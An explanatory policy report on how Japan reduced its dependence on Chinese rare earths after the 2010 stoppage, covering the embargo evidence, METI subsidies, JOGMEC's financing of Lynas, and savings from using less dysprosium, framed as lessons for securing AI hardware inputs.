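# Lessons from Japan's rare earth de-risking for securing AI compute inputs

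## What happened in 2010, and what gives a supplier leverage?

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use, mostly in small quantities, in magnets, lasers, jet engines and electronics. China refines most of the world's supply. In September 2010, during a diplomatic quarrel over a fishing boat, shipments from China to Japan stopped or slowed for about two months. Japan was then buying almost 90% of its rare earths from China, and its government set out to reduce that dependence by investing in mines abroad, recycling, using less material and stockpiling. This kind of policy is usually called de-risking, which means reducing the harm a supplier could do by stopping sales, without ending trade with it.

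Japan began reducing its reliance on Chinese rare earths earlier than most countries, so its record now interests people who worry about other materials. China has since placed export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. AI hardware makers also rely on specialised inputs for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. To judge whether Japan's methods would work for these materials, it helps to know what happened in 2010 and why a shortage of something so cheap alarmed such a rich country.

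### From ore to magnet

*China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) explains that rare earths, despite their name, are fairly common in the earth's crust, but they seldom occur in concentrations worth mining, and nobody can mine them one at a time. The light rare earths, which include cerium, lanthanum, neodymium and praseodymium, are much more abundant than the heavy ones, which are chiefly dysprosium and terbium. Most analysts also count yttrium as heavy. In monazite, a common ore mineral, cerium makes up 43% of the rare earth content on average, neodymium 16% and dysprosium 0.6%. A miner who wants one kilogram of dysprosium from such ore therefore also digs up about 70 kilograms of cerium, which is already in oversupply.

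Magnets account for around 95% of rare earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr) combine with iron and boron to make some of the strongest permanent magnets in industry. Small additions of the heavy rare earths dysprosium or terbium keep those magnets from losing their strength when hot, as in a car's motor. Most heavy rare earths come from clays in southern China and Myanmar, where warm, wet weather has leached the elements out of the bedrock. Myanmar's output goes to China.

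Turning rare earth ore into magnets takes several industrial steps. Workers crush the ore and concentrate the useful minerals. A chemical plant then splits the mixture into single elements. This step, called separation, can take hundreds of stages because the elements behave so alike. Other plants turn the resulting oxides into metal, the metal into alloy powder, and the powder into magnets. China's share is larger at the later steps. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of sintered permanent magnets, which factories press from powder and fuse with heat. Its share of those magnets was about half in 2005. Since 2024, new American projects and higher Malaysian output have reduced its refining share to 85%, according to IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*.

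The Mountain Pass mine in California led the world in rare earth production in the 1980s but closed in 2002. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) attributes China's rise to lower costs, poor environmental regulation and state investment. The Chinese government at first encouraged exports, refunding value-added tax to exporters from 1985. It later began restricting them because Chinese manufacturers wanted the material themselves. *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* (Wang, Cook and Teixeira) reports that the government ended the refunds in 2005, added export duties in 2007 and cut its export quotas every year from 2005 to 2010.

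The cut in 2010 was by far the deepest. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce reduced the quota for the rest of the year by 72%, which brought the annual total down by almost 40%. Japan's trade minister, Masayuki Naoshima, raised the cut at a ministerial dialogue in August, and Financial News (2026) reports that the Chinese side dismissed it as too trivial for such a meeting. So Japanese buyers were already anxious about supply some weeks before the collision that drew wide attention to the issue.

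### The autumn of 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels in the East China Sea near the Senkaku islands, which China also claims and calls the Diaoyu. Japan sent the crew home but held the captain, Zhan Qixiong, and on 19 September extended his detention. Beijing had expected a quick release, as in earlier cases. It cancelled official exchanges, arrested four Japanese citizens for allegedly photographing military sites, and had increasingly senior officials demand the captain's release, up to Premier Wen Jiabao.

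According to traders, rare earth shipments from China to Japan stopped on Tuesday 21 September 2010. Trading company officials quoted in *Traders* (Yuasa, 2010), an Associated Press report from that Friday, understood that the suspension applied only to Japan. Japan took half of China's rare earth exports at the time. According to the same report, Japanese users had several months' worth in stock.

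Japan freed the captain on 25 September. Chinese customs offices began to clear some cargoes a few days later, but traders kept reporting delays into the first half of November. *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (Seaman, 2012) puts the whole stoppage at nearly two months.

Prices kept climbing long after that. They rose tenfold in the year after the incident, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue*. Even cerium, the most plentiful rare earth, went from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to more than $150, according to Human Progress, a project that tracks long-run economic data. Prices peaked in the summer of 2011, more than half a year after shipments resumed, so the stoppage cannot explain the spike by itself. The smaller quotas restricted supply to every foreign buyer. Japanese companies also rushed to build stocks during and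 after the interruption, which RUSI's *Japan's Responses to China's Supply Chain Dominance* says aggravated a bubble that lasted over a year.

### Was there an embargo?

China never announced an embargo on rare earth exports to Japan. In late September, the commerce minister, Chen Deming, suggested that Chinese companies might be holding back shipments out of patriotism. On 8 October, Premier Wen Jiabao denied that China had obstructed the trade or would do so.

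*How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (Johnston, 2013) makes the most careful case against a deliberate embargo. Johnston reasoned that an order from Beijing would have cut imports of every kind of rare earth at every Japanese port, and checked this against Japanese customs records. Four ports handle most of the imports and the records use six categories, which gives 24 port-category pairs to compare each month. Imports rose from August to September in 46% of these pairs. This proves little because the stoppage reportedly began on 21 September and a cargo takes three to five days to cross. But imports still rose in 17% of the pairs in October, when any embargo should have been at its height, and in 41% in November, while the *New York Times* was reporting that the ban continued. When imports of a material fell at one port, they mostly did not fall at the others. Johnston concluded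 that if Beijing had ordered an embargo, it was carried out very unevenly.

The French think tank Ifri pointed out in September 2010 that exporters had nearly used up the year's quota of just over 30,000 tonnes, so shipments might have dwindled even without political pressure. *'Power Shift' in East Asia?* (Hagstrom 2012) also found no unambiguous evidence that the halt was a Chinese pressure tactic.

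Japanese buyers, however, reported disruption. In October 2010, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) surveyed 152 companies. Of the 66 that replied, 31 traded in rare earths, and all 31 reported trouble. According to Vekasi, 35% reported that Chinese customs had refused their exports and 45% that goods had been stuck in the customs area at the port. Vekasi acknowledges that these companies had a motive to exaggerate, but Wang and colleagues add evidence that does not depend on them. A China-based rare earth executive told the newspaper *Asahi* that customs officials had given instructions to stop exports until the 29th. Industry observers did not expect producers to exhaust their quotas before late October. In 2012, an article in the Communist Party's *People's Daily* more or less conceded that China had halted shipments. Wang and colleagues also doubt that monthly customs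 totals could reveal such a disruption, because the totals combine cheap cerium with costly heavy elements and smooth over stoppages that varied from week to week.

The traders' complaints and the monthly import totals conflict less than the scholars' argument suggests. Even Johnston's October figures imply that imports fell or stayed the same in about 20 of the 24 cases. An informal instruction to customs offices, unevenly applied and soon relaxed, would produce both unanimous complaints and patchy totals. Some such instruction probably existed, but it is still unclear who gave it. Japanese officials later told researchers that they had understood it to come from the central government. Johnston heard from Chinese contacts that customs officers might have acted on their own, though he thought this would be out of character for a Chinese bureaucracy.

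Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China's rare-earth policy* (2010) noted that Japan could hardly take the embargo to the World Trade Organization (WTO), because China neither acknowledged nor documented it. The quotas were easier to challenge because China had published them. In March 2012 Japan joined the United States and the European Union in a complaint against them, Japan's first against China at the WTO. China defended its restrictions as environmental protection, and the WTO rejected that defence in 2014. The quotas still stayed in force through 2014, four years after the deep cut, so the case was little help to factories with a few months of stock.

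### Tokyo's response

The Japanese government moved much faster than the lawyers. In October 2010 it prepared ¥100 billion, then about $1.2 billion, for rare earths within a much larger supplementary budget. The money was for finding new supply, recycling, reducing use or finding substitutes, and stockpiling. A METI official, Tsutomu Murasaki, told Reuters that, given two years, Japan could establish a steady supply by developing substitutes and recycling while mines opened around the world. He was far too hopeful. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, estimates that Japan still imports 60 to 70% of its rare earths from China.

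The best record of who received the money covers METI's subsidies to companies, about ¥42 billion ($513 million). AFP's *Japan to offer rare earth subsidies for rare earths* (2011) reported that ¥33.1 billion of this would go to 160 private projects, with the rest to follow later in the year, and that the ministry hoped to cut consumption by 10,000 tonnes a year. Vekasi gives the split:

| Purpose of the project | Number |
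|---|---|
| Using less rare earth, or a substitute | 65 |
| Recycling | 62 |
| Experiments and assessment of facilities | 26 |
| Diversifying supply | 7 |

The low count of seven projects out of 160 mostly reflects which budget paid for what, not neglect of new mines. For mines, the package strengthened the power of government-affiliated bodies to guarantee loans and buy shares. The main one was JOGMEC, the state organisation that invests in and lends to mineral projects and keeps stockpiles, and it later backed the Australian miner Lynas. By 3 October, Japanese officials were also already negotiating with Mongolia over new mines.

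Japan would probably have done some of this because of the quotas and prices alone. The trading company Sumitomo had agreed to a rare earth venture in Kazakhstan in June 2010, before the July quota cut and the collision. To test whether the political threat mattered, Vekasi used a statistical model of monthly trade from 2005 to 2014 and compared Japan with the United States, where buyers faced the same Chinese quotas and similar prices but no political threat. She concluded that the threat set off Japan's drive to diversify, and that a country without one does not diversify aggressively. Two countries and one shock are weak evidence for a general rule, but the timing of the spending fits her account.

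### What gives a supplier leverage

A supplier has leverage when it can extract concessions by threatening to withhold something the buyer cannot quickly replace. The amount of leverage depends on the supplier's share of the supply, the stocks the buyer holds, the time the buyer would need to find a replacement, and the value of the output that would stop compared with the value of the material.

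A supplier's leverage depends on its share of the most concentrated stage of the supply chain. An Australian mine gives Japan little protection if only Chinese plants can separate the rare earths it produces. A supplier with a near-monopoly also doesn't have to persuade other sellers to join in, which is usually the difficulty with sanctions. But to cut off one customer completely, it has to monitor what all its other customers resell. After 2010, Japanese trading houses brought in material through intermediaries, and Seaman found that Japan's sources in 2011 included Laos, which had no working rare earth mine.

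Companies with several months of material in stock can sit out a two-month interruption, but they lose that protection once a cut-off outlasts the stock. How long a stock lasts depends on other supply and on how much users can cut demand. In Solís and Tagami's *What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy?*, Tagami, a researcher at Tokyo's Institute of Geoeconomics, likewise judges stocks effective mainly against short shortages. In 2010, Japan released the captain four days after the shipments stopped, long before any well-stocked plant would have run out. If rare earths had any part in that decision (China was also applying several other kinds of pressure), it was because Japan feared what might come next. Wang and colleagues stress that the Japanese saw the stoppage as indefinite.

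Buyers can replace a lost supply with a new mine, a different material or a design that needs less, and how long this takes varies greatly with the use. By 2012, some Japanese makers of high-end glass had replaced the cerium in their polishing powders with other materials, including zirconium. The Kazakh venture took about two years to open its first plant. Dysprosium is much harder to replace in motors that run hot, and until 2025 hardly anyone outside China produced it on a commercial scale.

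Rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet but less than 1% of the value of a car, and IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) calculates that tripling their price would add 0.1% to the price of the car. Without the magnet, however, the carmaker may have no car to sell. The agency estimates that $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk if China fully enforced the rare earth controls it announced in October 2025 and then suspended for a year. That figure is a ceiling on losses, not a forecast, because it counts everything exposed to a complete stop. The supplier gives up a small amount of revenue and puts a very large amount of other companies' revenue at risk, which explains the alarm. But because rare earths are such a small share of a car's value, the buyer can afford to pay several times the Chinese price for material from elsewhere,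 provided that somebody produces it.

A cut-off may also reduce the supplier's own output. In 2010 Chinese factories that relied on Japanese components began to complain before the shipments resumed, and Seaman thinks their complaints helped to end the stoppage. Carrying out the threat also weakens it, because the buyer then has a reason to find other sources. China got its captain back but no concession on the islands, and Japan responded by spending a billion dollars on other sources. When the dispute resumed in 2012, the Chinese press suggested another cut-off, but China had not imposed one by October, when Seaman was writing. Japan's demand had by then fallen steeply, partly because of a weak economy and the 2011 earthquake.

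## How did JOGMEC and Lynas build a supply outside China?

In the autumn of 2010, Lynas was one of the few companies outside China that could promise Japan rare earths within a year or two. The Australian miner had a deposit in Western Australia and was struggling to pay for an unfinished refinery in Malaysia. Sojitz, a Japanese trading house, needed supplies for its customers' factories, and the October package had just given JOGMEC wider powers to back foreign mines. In November, about two months after the trawler collision, the three announced an alliance. Lynas took about seven more years to make an annual profit, and it would probably have failed before then without lenders willing to wait for repayment.

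### What JOGMEC can do

The Japanese government created JOGMEC in 2004 by merging a state oil body and a state metals body, and put it under METI, the trade ministry. According to Hui's *Japan's global rare earths quest holds lessons for the US and Europe*, JOGMEC turned to rare earths only after the 2010 stoppage.

JOGMEC can buy shares in a mining company or in a single project. Shares entitle it to part of any profit, but shareholders are the first to lose money if the project fails. In a recent example outside rare earths, JOGMEC and the trading company Hanwa signed a non-binding letter about investing up to $30 million in a battery-graphite plant in the United Arab Emirates for a 15% stake, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. JOGMEC also pays for early exploration, as it has since 2020 at a heavy rare earth deposit in Namibia.

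JOGMEC can also lend, or guarantee private bank loans by promising to repay the banks if the borrower cannot. Private banks lent $300 million to the Caserones copper mine in Chile under a JOGMEC guarantee, according to JBIC, Japan's state bank for overseas projects. A guarantee costs the government little at the outset, and banks can lend on easier terms because the Japanese state carries the risk.

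The last tool is a supply contract. JOGMEC leaves the selling to a trading house, which signs an offtake agreement for a set share or quantity of the project's future output and resells the material to manufacturers. The contract gives Japan a claim on the metal. It also gives the mine a customer before production starts, which helps the owners raise the rest of the money.

JOGMEC is supposed to share the risk with private companies. When Hui wrote, state funding could cover at most half of an exploration project, though the government was considering lifting that cap. JOGMEC and Sojitz invest in Lynas through a jointly owned company, Japan Australia Rare Earths (JARE), according to *Lynas gets $134 million funding from Japan to boost output*.

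### Why a private lender would not have done it

A lender earns only interest, however well the borrower does, so it worries mostly about bad outcomes. For a rare earth refinery outside China, the worst likely outcome was a fall in prices. Chinese output and export rules largely determined those prices, so a bank's risk would have depended on decisions in Beijing.

Lynas also had higher costs than its Chinese rivals. Separating rare earths produces large volumes of acidic waste and thousands of tonnes of mildly radioactive residue. Davis and Notoya report in *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China* that Chinese plants have often disposed of theirs under light regulation. Kosuke Uemura, the chief executive of Sojitz, told them that the gap in costs was "absolutely unbridgeable" and that the venture needed public backing. His company receives that backing, so he has an interest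 in saying this, but the later history of Lynas and its American rival mostly supports his claim.

Most of the benefit would also go to someone other than the lender. If supplies from Lynas kept a Toyota factory open during a Chinese cut-off, Toyota and its workers would gain, but the bank would still collect only its interest. A government can count the open factory as part of its return, but few governments had an institution that could finance projects on that basis. Kotaro Shimizu, an analyst at Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting, told Hui that the American and European bodies dealing with rare earths did research but could not finance projects.

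Private investors liked rare earths while prices were high. Lynas shares rose about 150% in 2010, according to Eco-Business' *Lynas seals Japan rare earth sales deal*. Lynas might therefore have found more private money during the boom, on some terms, but private lenders seem much less likely to have waited through the years that followed.

### From Mount Weld to Japan

Lynas mines and concentrates its ore at Mount Weld, an open pit in a remote part of Western Australia. Ships carry the concentrate about 8,000 kilometres to Kuantan, on the east coast of Malaysia, where Lynas dissolves the rare earths and separates them into oxides. The oxides travel another 5,000 kilometres to Japan, and Sojitz distributes them to magnet makers. More recently, Lynas has added a plant at Kalgoorlie, also in Western Australia, that does the first chemical processing of part of the concentrate. It produces a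 mixed rare earth carbonate, which Lynas separates at Kuantan.

Until 2025, Kuantan was the only large separation plant operating outside China, which made it the most valuable part of the venture to Japan.

Kuantan was also the hardest part to build. In November 2010 the partners hoped to ship 1,000 to 3,000 tonnes of rare earths in the last quarter of 2011 and more than 9,000 tonnes a year by early 2013, according to the blog Mining Flash (2010). People living near the plant opposed it fiercely and challenged it in court, mainly over its radioactive residue. Lynas had to rewrite its waste plan several times before it could start. Sojitz received its first large shipments from Kuantan in 2012, according to Davis and Notoya.

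The delay was shorter than those at many mining projects, but prices peaked in the summer of 2011, while Lynas was still fighting lawsuits. If the plant had opened on time, Lynas would have sold its first oxides near the top of the market and paid down some of its debt.

### How much Japan paid, and for what

Published figures for the 2011 financing range from $225 million to $325 million. Niessner, in *Lynas firms up Japanese offtake plans*, gives $225 million for the loan from JOGMEC and Sojitz. The usual total of $250 million, which Hui and Davis and Notoya all report, covers both loans and shares, so the shares must account for the other $25 million.

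Reports from around the time of the deal gave higher figures. Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, reported about $300 million, according to Eco-Business. Mining Journal's *Finance agreement boosts Lynas* put the package at $325 million, and *FIRB backs Lynas' Japanese deal* reported that the partners' joint company could lend Lynas that amount after clearance from the Foreign Investment Review Board, which screens foreign investment in Australia. These were probably ceilings or earlier versions of the deal, since later accounts agree on the lower figures. By coincidence, Lynas also borrowed $225 million, unrelated to the Japanese financing, from the private American investment firm Mount Kellett to finish the delayed plant, as Law360's *Lynas Raises $225M For Malaysian Mining Project* reports.

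In return, Sojitz obtained the right to at least 8,500 tonnes of rare earth oxides a year and became the sole distributor of Lynas products in Japan, according to *Lynas deals on Mount Weld*. The contract ran for ten years. NHK estimated that 8,500 tonnes would meet nearly 30% of Japan's annual demand. Japan bought its claim on this supply with about a fifth of the $1.2 billion the government had set aside for rare earths, but the refinery was not yet running.

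### The price collapse

Rare earth prices fell steeply after the summer of 2011. Japanese companies that had rushed to build stocks could stop buying for a while, and some users had found substitutes or learned to use less. Lynas therefore began selling into a falling market, with two large debts and a new plant not yet working at full capacity.

By 2016 Lynas was close to failing. The Japanese lenders restructured their loan that year to keep it in business, according to Hui. They also let Lynas postpone its interest payments for all of 2016. Six years later, they still had not required payment or charged a penalty or extra interest on the postponed amount.

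Lynas recovered slowly. It made its first annual profit, about A$53 million, in the year to June 2018. It produced about 5,400 tonnes of NdPr in 2018, so the refinery was running steadily by then. Japan had waited roughly a year for the first large shipments and seven years for a supplier that could support itself.

In 2019 the lenders eased the terms again and extended the loan to 2030. Argus, a commodity news service, reported that they cut principal repayments to nominal amounts for several years so that Lynas could keep its cash for expansion. They also dropped a "cash sweep", a clause that gives lenders first claim on spare cash, according to Mining Weekly's *Lynas extends JARE debt*. To protect themselves, they required Lynas to repay A$30 million early if Malaysia did not renew the refinery's licence by the end of that year.

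The loan terms in Lynas Rare Earths' *JARE Supports Lynas' Development with New Agreements* (2022) show how generous the lenders had become. Lynas then owed $141 million at 2.5% interest, or about $3.5 million a year. It had to repay only $2 million every six months until the end of 2023, with larger instalments of $10 million to $12 million starting a year later. In 2022 JARE also lifted restrictions on dividends, borrowing and capital spending, and bought $9 million of new shares to help Lynas explore beneath the existing mine. In 2023 it waived $11.5 million in old interest.

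In return for this patience, Lynas gave Japanese buyers priority over other customers for up to 7,200 tonnes of NdPr a year until 2038, as part of the 2019 restructuring. The priority applies only if Lynas does not suffer an "opportunity loss", so Lynas never has to sell to Japan for less than it could get elsewhere. In a shortage, Japan can count on being offered the material, but it has to pay the going rate.

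### Molycorp had no such lender

Lynas's American rival, Molycorp, went through the same boom and collapse. It sold shares to the public in July 2010 to pay for reopening its Mountain Pass mine in California. The company expected to spend about $500 million and had a market value of $2.55 billion by December, according to Reuters (2010). That month the Japanese company Sumitomo agreed to buy $100 million of Molycorp's shares and lend it $30 million in exchange for a guaranteed seven-year supply, so Uemura's recollection that Lynas was "the only option" for Japan is a little too strong.

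Molycorp went on to spend well over $1 billion at Mountain Pass. In 2012 it bought Neo Material Technologies, a Canadian company that made rare earth products, for about $1.3 billion. It also borrowed $650 million at 10% interest, so it had to pay $65 million a year on that debt whatever the price of rare earths. In June 2015 Molycorp filed for bankruptcy with debts of about $1.7 billion. The mine stopped operating, and two years later a group of buyers paid about $20 million for it and sent its concentrate to China for processing.

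Molycorp had worse lenders than Lynas, but it also made worse choices. It bought an expensive company at the wrong time and owed far more money. Lynas also cut its own costs and got its refinery to work, so the comparison doesn't prove that Japanese money alone saved it. But in 2016 Lynas needed a lender that would accept a year without interest to secure future supply. Molycorp's bondholders had no reason to care whether American factories could buy neodymium outside China, and no public body stepped in.

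Japan itself provided a modest sum, a little under $400 million over twelve years, through the 2011 financing, the 2022 shares and a further purchase of A$200 million (about $134 million) in 2023. Lynas is repaying the loan part of it. Lynas made a record profit of A$541 million in the year to June 2022, according to Lynas Rare Earths' *2022 Annual Report* (2022).

Lynas's profits still follow the price of NdPr. Lynas Rare Earths' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) shows that they fell to A$8.0 million in the year to June 2025, then rose again to A$222.4 million the next year. Over the same period, the Chinese domestic price of NdPr rose from $55.0 to $100.8 a kilogram. Private investors returned as prices rose, and Lynas raised about A$930 million that year by selling new shares, more than Japan had invested since 2011.

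### Heavy rare earths

Until 2025 this supply included only light rare earths. Mount Weld ore contains small amounts of dysprosium and terbium, but Lynas had no plant to separate them, and Japan still depended on China for both.

In 2023, JARE bought A$200 million of Lynas shares, which raised its stake from 0.3% to about 3% and helped pay for heavy rare earth separation and more NdPr production. In return, JARE received a right to up to 65% of the dysprosium and terbium that Lynas would produce from Mount Weld ore, according to Sojitz and JOGMEC's *Securing Supply of Heavy Rare Earths to Japan*.

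Lynas produced its first dysprosium at Kuantan in May 2025, as Argus (2025) reported, and its first terbium soon after. Sojitz began importing both to Japan that October, fifteen years after the trawler incident, but declined to disclose volumes or prices, according to *Japan's Sojitz begins importing heavy rare earths from Australia*. In March 2026 Lynas added samarium, which is used in a different type of heat-resistant magnet.

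That same month the partners replaced the supply terms with a new agreement lasting until 2038, described in Lynas Rare Earths' *Enhanced JARE Agreement for Japanese Industry* (2026). Lynas will offer Japanese industry 75% of the heavy rare earth oxides it produces. JARE has committed to buy only 50% of production, so Japan can choose whether to buy the other 25%. For light rare earths, JARE must buy 5,000 tonnes of NdPr a year at a market-linked price of at least $110 a kilogram.

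This price floor applies only to NdPr. Lynas sells heavy oxides at prices that cause it no opportunity loss, which in practice means the prices other customers would pay.

| Year | What Japan provided | What Japan could claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Loan of $225 million and about $25 million in shares | At least 8,500 tonnes of oxides a year for ten years |
| 2019 | Loan extended to 2030, with small repayments at first | Priority for up to 7,200 tonnes of NdPr a year until 2038 |
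| 2023 | A$200 million in shares | Up to 65% of dysprosium and terbium from Mount Weld ore |
| 2026 | Promise to buy 5,000 tonnes of NdPr a year at $110 a kilogram or more, and half of all heavy oxides | Up to 75% of all heavy oxides; the 7,200 tonnes of NdPr as before |

The price floor is a bigger commitment than the 2011 loan. It guarantees Lynas at least $550 million a year if it can deliver the tonnes. At the Chinese domestic price of June 2026, Japan would pay about $9 a kilogram above the market, or $46 million a year. At the price a year earlier, the difference would have been $275 million a year, more than JOGMEC and Sojitz invested in 2011. Buyers get very little back if prices rise sharply, because Lynas pays JARE 30% of what it earns above $150 a kilogram, up to $10 million a year. On 5,000 tonnes, it would reach that limit at around $157.

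The two sides will review the arrangement every year, including whether there is enough money for it, so the price floor may not last until 2038. Lynas did not say how JARE and the factories that use the NdPr will split the extra cost. The US government has since given Lynas a similar guarantee for a shorter period.

The price floor protects Lynas from the kind of price fall that nearly ruined it after 2011. In 2016 its lenders had to rescue it after prices had already fallen. Under the new agreement Lynas knows its minimum price in advance, so a price war by Chinese producers would cost Japan money but would not close the refinery.

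### What Lynas produces now

Lynas reported these volumes in the Lynas Rare Earths' *Quarterly Report for the Period Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), in tonnes of finished oxide:

| Quarter ending | NdPr | Dysprosium and terbium | All rare earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2,003 | 9 | 3,993 |
| December 2025 | 1,404 | 26 | 2,382 |
| March 2026 | 1,996 | 8 | 3,233 |
| June 2026 | 1,857 | 19 | 3,481 |
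| Full year | 7,260 | 62 | 13,089 |

In the quarter to September 2026, Lynas produced 4,254 tonnes in total, including 2,082 tonnes of NdPr, according to International Business Times' *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%* (2026). Most of the rest is cerium and lanthanum. Lynas does not publish separate figures for dysprosium and terbium.

Lynas produces enough NdPr to matter to Japan. The 5,000 tonnes that JARE must buy equal 69% of what Lynas made in the year to June 2026, and Japan's full claim of 7,200 tonnes would take almost all of it. But Lynas has grown more slowly than it planned. In 2019 it aimed to produce 10,500 tonnes a year by 2025, and it is still about 3,000 tonnes short.

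Heavy rare earth output is tiny by comparison. Half of 62 tonnes is 31 tonnes, and 75% is about 47. Output also varies from quarter to quarter, partly because Lynas carries unfinished material over into the next.

It is hard to say what share of Japanese demand this meets, because the trade ministry keeps the demand figures secret. An official told Argus that the ministry does not want China to know them. In 2023 a Sojitz representative told Argus that the heavy rare earths due to Japan, then 65% of Lynas's planned output, would cover around 30% of domestic demand. At that rate, the 75% that Japan can now claim would cover about 35%, and Lynas's entire planned output would cover a little under half. Sojitz made this estimate two years before Lynas had produced any dysprosium, so it assumes a plant running as planned. The first year's 62 tonnes probably covered much less.

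Japan still buys 60% to 70% of its rare earth imports from China, so Lynas and all other foreign suppliers together provide at most 30% to 40%. These overall shares don't measure how safe Japan's supply is, because they can hide a near-total dependence on China for particular elements.

Lynas is building a larger plant at Kuantan to supply more heavy rare earths. It expects to produce gadolinium in the second half of 2027 and yttrium in early 2028, followed by lutetium. The estimated cost has risen from about A$180 million to A$294 million. Lynas attributes the increase to customers' purity requirements, general cost inflation and the higher price of equipment from outside China.

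Lynas will produce all of these heavy oxides at Kuantan, where it already separates its light rare earths. In March 2026 Malaysia renewed the refinery's licence for ten years, after a series of three-year licences. The longer term removes one of the risks that worried the lenders in 2019. But the supply still depends on a single site, which Lynas planned to close for about a month of maintenance in the last quarter of 2026.

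## What did recycling, thrift and stockpiles add?

Lynas could cover only part of Japan's needs, so the government also paid companies to use less rare earth and to recover it from scrap, and it widened its reserve of metals. These ideas predate the trawler collision. A July 2009 government strategy already listed recycling, substitutes and stockpiles alongside foreign mines, according to METI's *中間取りまとめ* (2012), an interim report on recycling. Eight days before the collision, NIMS, Japan's state materials institute, announced a laboratory result in *High Coercivity Neodymium Magnet without Using Heavy Rare Earth Element Dysprosium* (2010). The October 2010 funding therefore sped up work already under way, and some of that work reached factories within about two years.

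### Using less dysprosium

Neodymium magnets need dysprosium or terbium in motors that run above about 100°C. Heat-resistant magnets used to need about one kilogram of dysprosium for every three of neodymium, according to Kyodo News PR Wire (2023).

Most of that dysprosium did very little. A sintered magnet consists of crystal grains a few thousandths of a millimetre across, separated by thin neodymium-rich layers. In a motor, the coils apply an opposing magnetic field, which can permanently reverse the magnetism of some grains if it is strong enough. A magnet's resistance to this reversal is its coercivity, which drops with heat. The reversal usually starts at a grain's surface, where the crystal is least perfect, and spreads inward. Dysprosium makes the crystal harder to reverse, so a grain needs it at the surface and hardly at all in the core. Dysprosium's magnetism also opposes the iron's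 and cancels some of it, so any surplus weakens the magnet.

Manufacturers originally melted dysprosium into the whole alloy. Durgun, Ohmer and colleagues, in *Toward Maximum Utilization of Heavy Rare Earths in Sintered Nd–Fe–B Magnets*, call these first-generation magnets and list two drawbacks, high dysprosium consumption and lost magnetic strength. In the newer process, grain boundary diffusion, the factory makes a magnet with little or no dysprosium, coats it with a dysprosium or terbium compound, and heats it. The layers between the grains melt first, and the dysprosium or terbium spreads inward through them into the outer part of each grain. Kim, Sasaki and colleagues at NIMS and Toyota describe this as a promising way to raise coercivity without the significant loss of strength that alloying causes.

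Because the dysprosium enters from outside, most of it stays within a few millimetres of the magnet's surface. This suits motor magnets, which are thin and face the strongest opposing fields at their edges, but it works less well in thick blocks.

Nissan was using the method by November 2012. The motor in its updated Leaf electric car contained 40% less dysprosium than conventional electric-car motors, according to Drives & Controls, a trade magazine. In *Development of Rare Earth-saving Magnet Using Localized Diffusion Method*, Higashi, Miyoshi and colleagues (2013) treated only the parts of a magnet where computer simulation showed a need. They saved about 30%, and the motor resisted demagnetisation as well as a conventional one.

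The national saving is harder to measure, because the industry association that reports Japan's rare earth demand counts dysprosium within a category called "other rare earths". *ロシアのレアアース資源* (渡邊, 2025), a study of Russian deposits, estimates dysprosium use from that category. Demand for the whole category fell from 700 tonnes in 2009 and 1,000 in 2010 to 559 in 2024. That gives 400 to 450 tonnes of dysprosium oxide in 2024, against roughly 550 in 2009 and 690 in 2010. Companies were probably building stocks in 2010, so 2009 is the fairer baseline, and the estimated fall since then is 19% to 28%. The estimate assumes that dysprosium still makes up 70 to 80% of the category. If magnet makers cut dysprosium faster than the other elements, the real fall was larger.

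Lower magnet production does not seem to explain the drop. Adamas Intelligence's *Japan's Rare Earth Consumption Dropped 9% in 2020* reports that Japan produced 12,400 tonnes of neodymium magnet alloy that year, compared with about 9,000 tonnes in METI's 2012 report.

The saving from surface-concentrated dysprosium is only 100 to 150 tonnes a year, less than 1% of the rare earths Japan uses. In Solís and Tagami, Tagami lists the technique among the reasons China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from 85% in 2009 to 58% in 2020, but a saving this small can explain very little of that fall. The saving matters because dysprosium is much harder to buy outside China than neodymium or cerium.

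### Magnets with no dysprosium at all

In July 2016 Honda and Daido Steel announced a hybrid-car motor whose magnets contained no heavy rare earths, and Honda put it in the Freed minivan that autumn. Daido makes these magnets by hot deformation, which means squeezing very fine-grained material while it is hot. This keeps the grains about a tenth as wide as those in a sintered magnet, and the magnetization of smaller grains is harder to reverse. Honda also had to change the shape of the magnets and the rotor.

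This removes the dependence on dysprosium entirely, but only in motors that can work with a lower coercivity. Electric-car motors and wind turbines need more than 3 tesla, according to Kim and colleagues. Hot-deformed magnets reach about 2 tesla without further treatment, and laboratory versions have reached 2.8. Daido was still working on the problem in July 2025, when its researchers presented magnets treated with neodymium and copper instead of dysprosium, according to the programme of REPM2025's *RE-Fe-B Magnets* (2025).

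The Japanese government also considers the problem unsolved. In March 2026, METI revised its 2023 policy for permanent magnets, *永久磁石に係る安定供給確保を図るための取組方針*, to add the aim that companies develop magnets free of heavy rare earths, and electric-car motors designed for them, in about three years. Designers can also avoid rare earth magnets altogether, but the motors are less efficient. METI calculates that a permanent-magnet motor in an air conditioner uses at least 30% less energy than an induction motor, which has no magnets.

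### How far did total demand fall?

Japan imported about 24,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2010, measured as oxide. It consumed 17,400 tonnes in 2020 and 18,835 in 2024. The fall of around 5,000 tonnes from 2010 to 2024 is about half of what METI hoped for when it handed out its subsidies in 2011. This figure is approximate because it compares imports with consumption, and some of the imports went into storage. 渡邊 warns that rare earth statistics can be wrong by 20 to 30%, which is as large as the fall.

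Some of the reduction in rare earth use had little to do with security. LED lamps, which were already replacing fluorescent ones, need about a tenth of the rare earths. In 2020, when consumption dropped by 9%, the pandemic had depressed car sales. But some users, such as glass polishers who had used cerium, did change materials because of the price spike.

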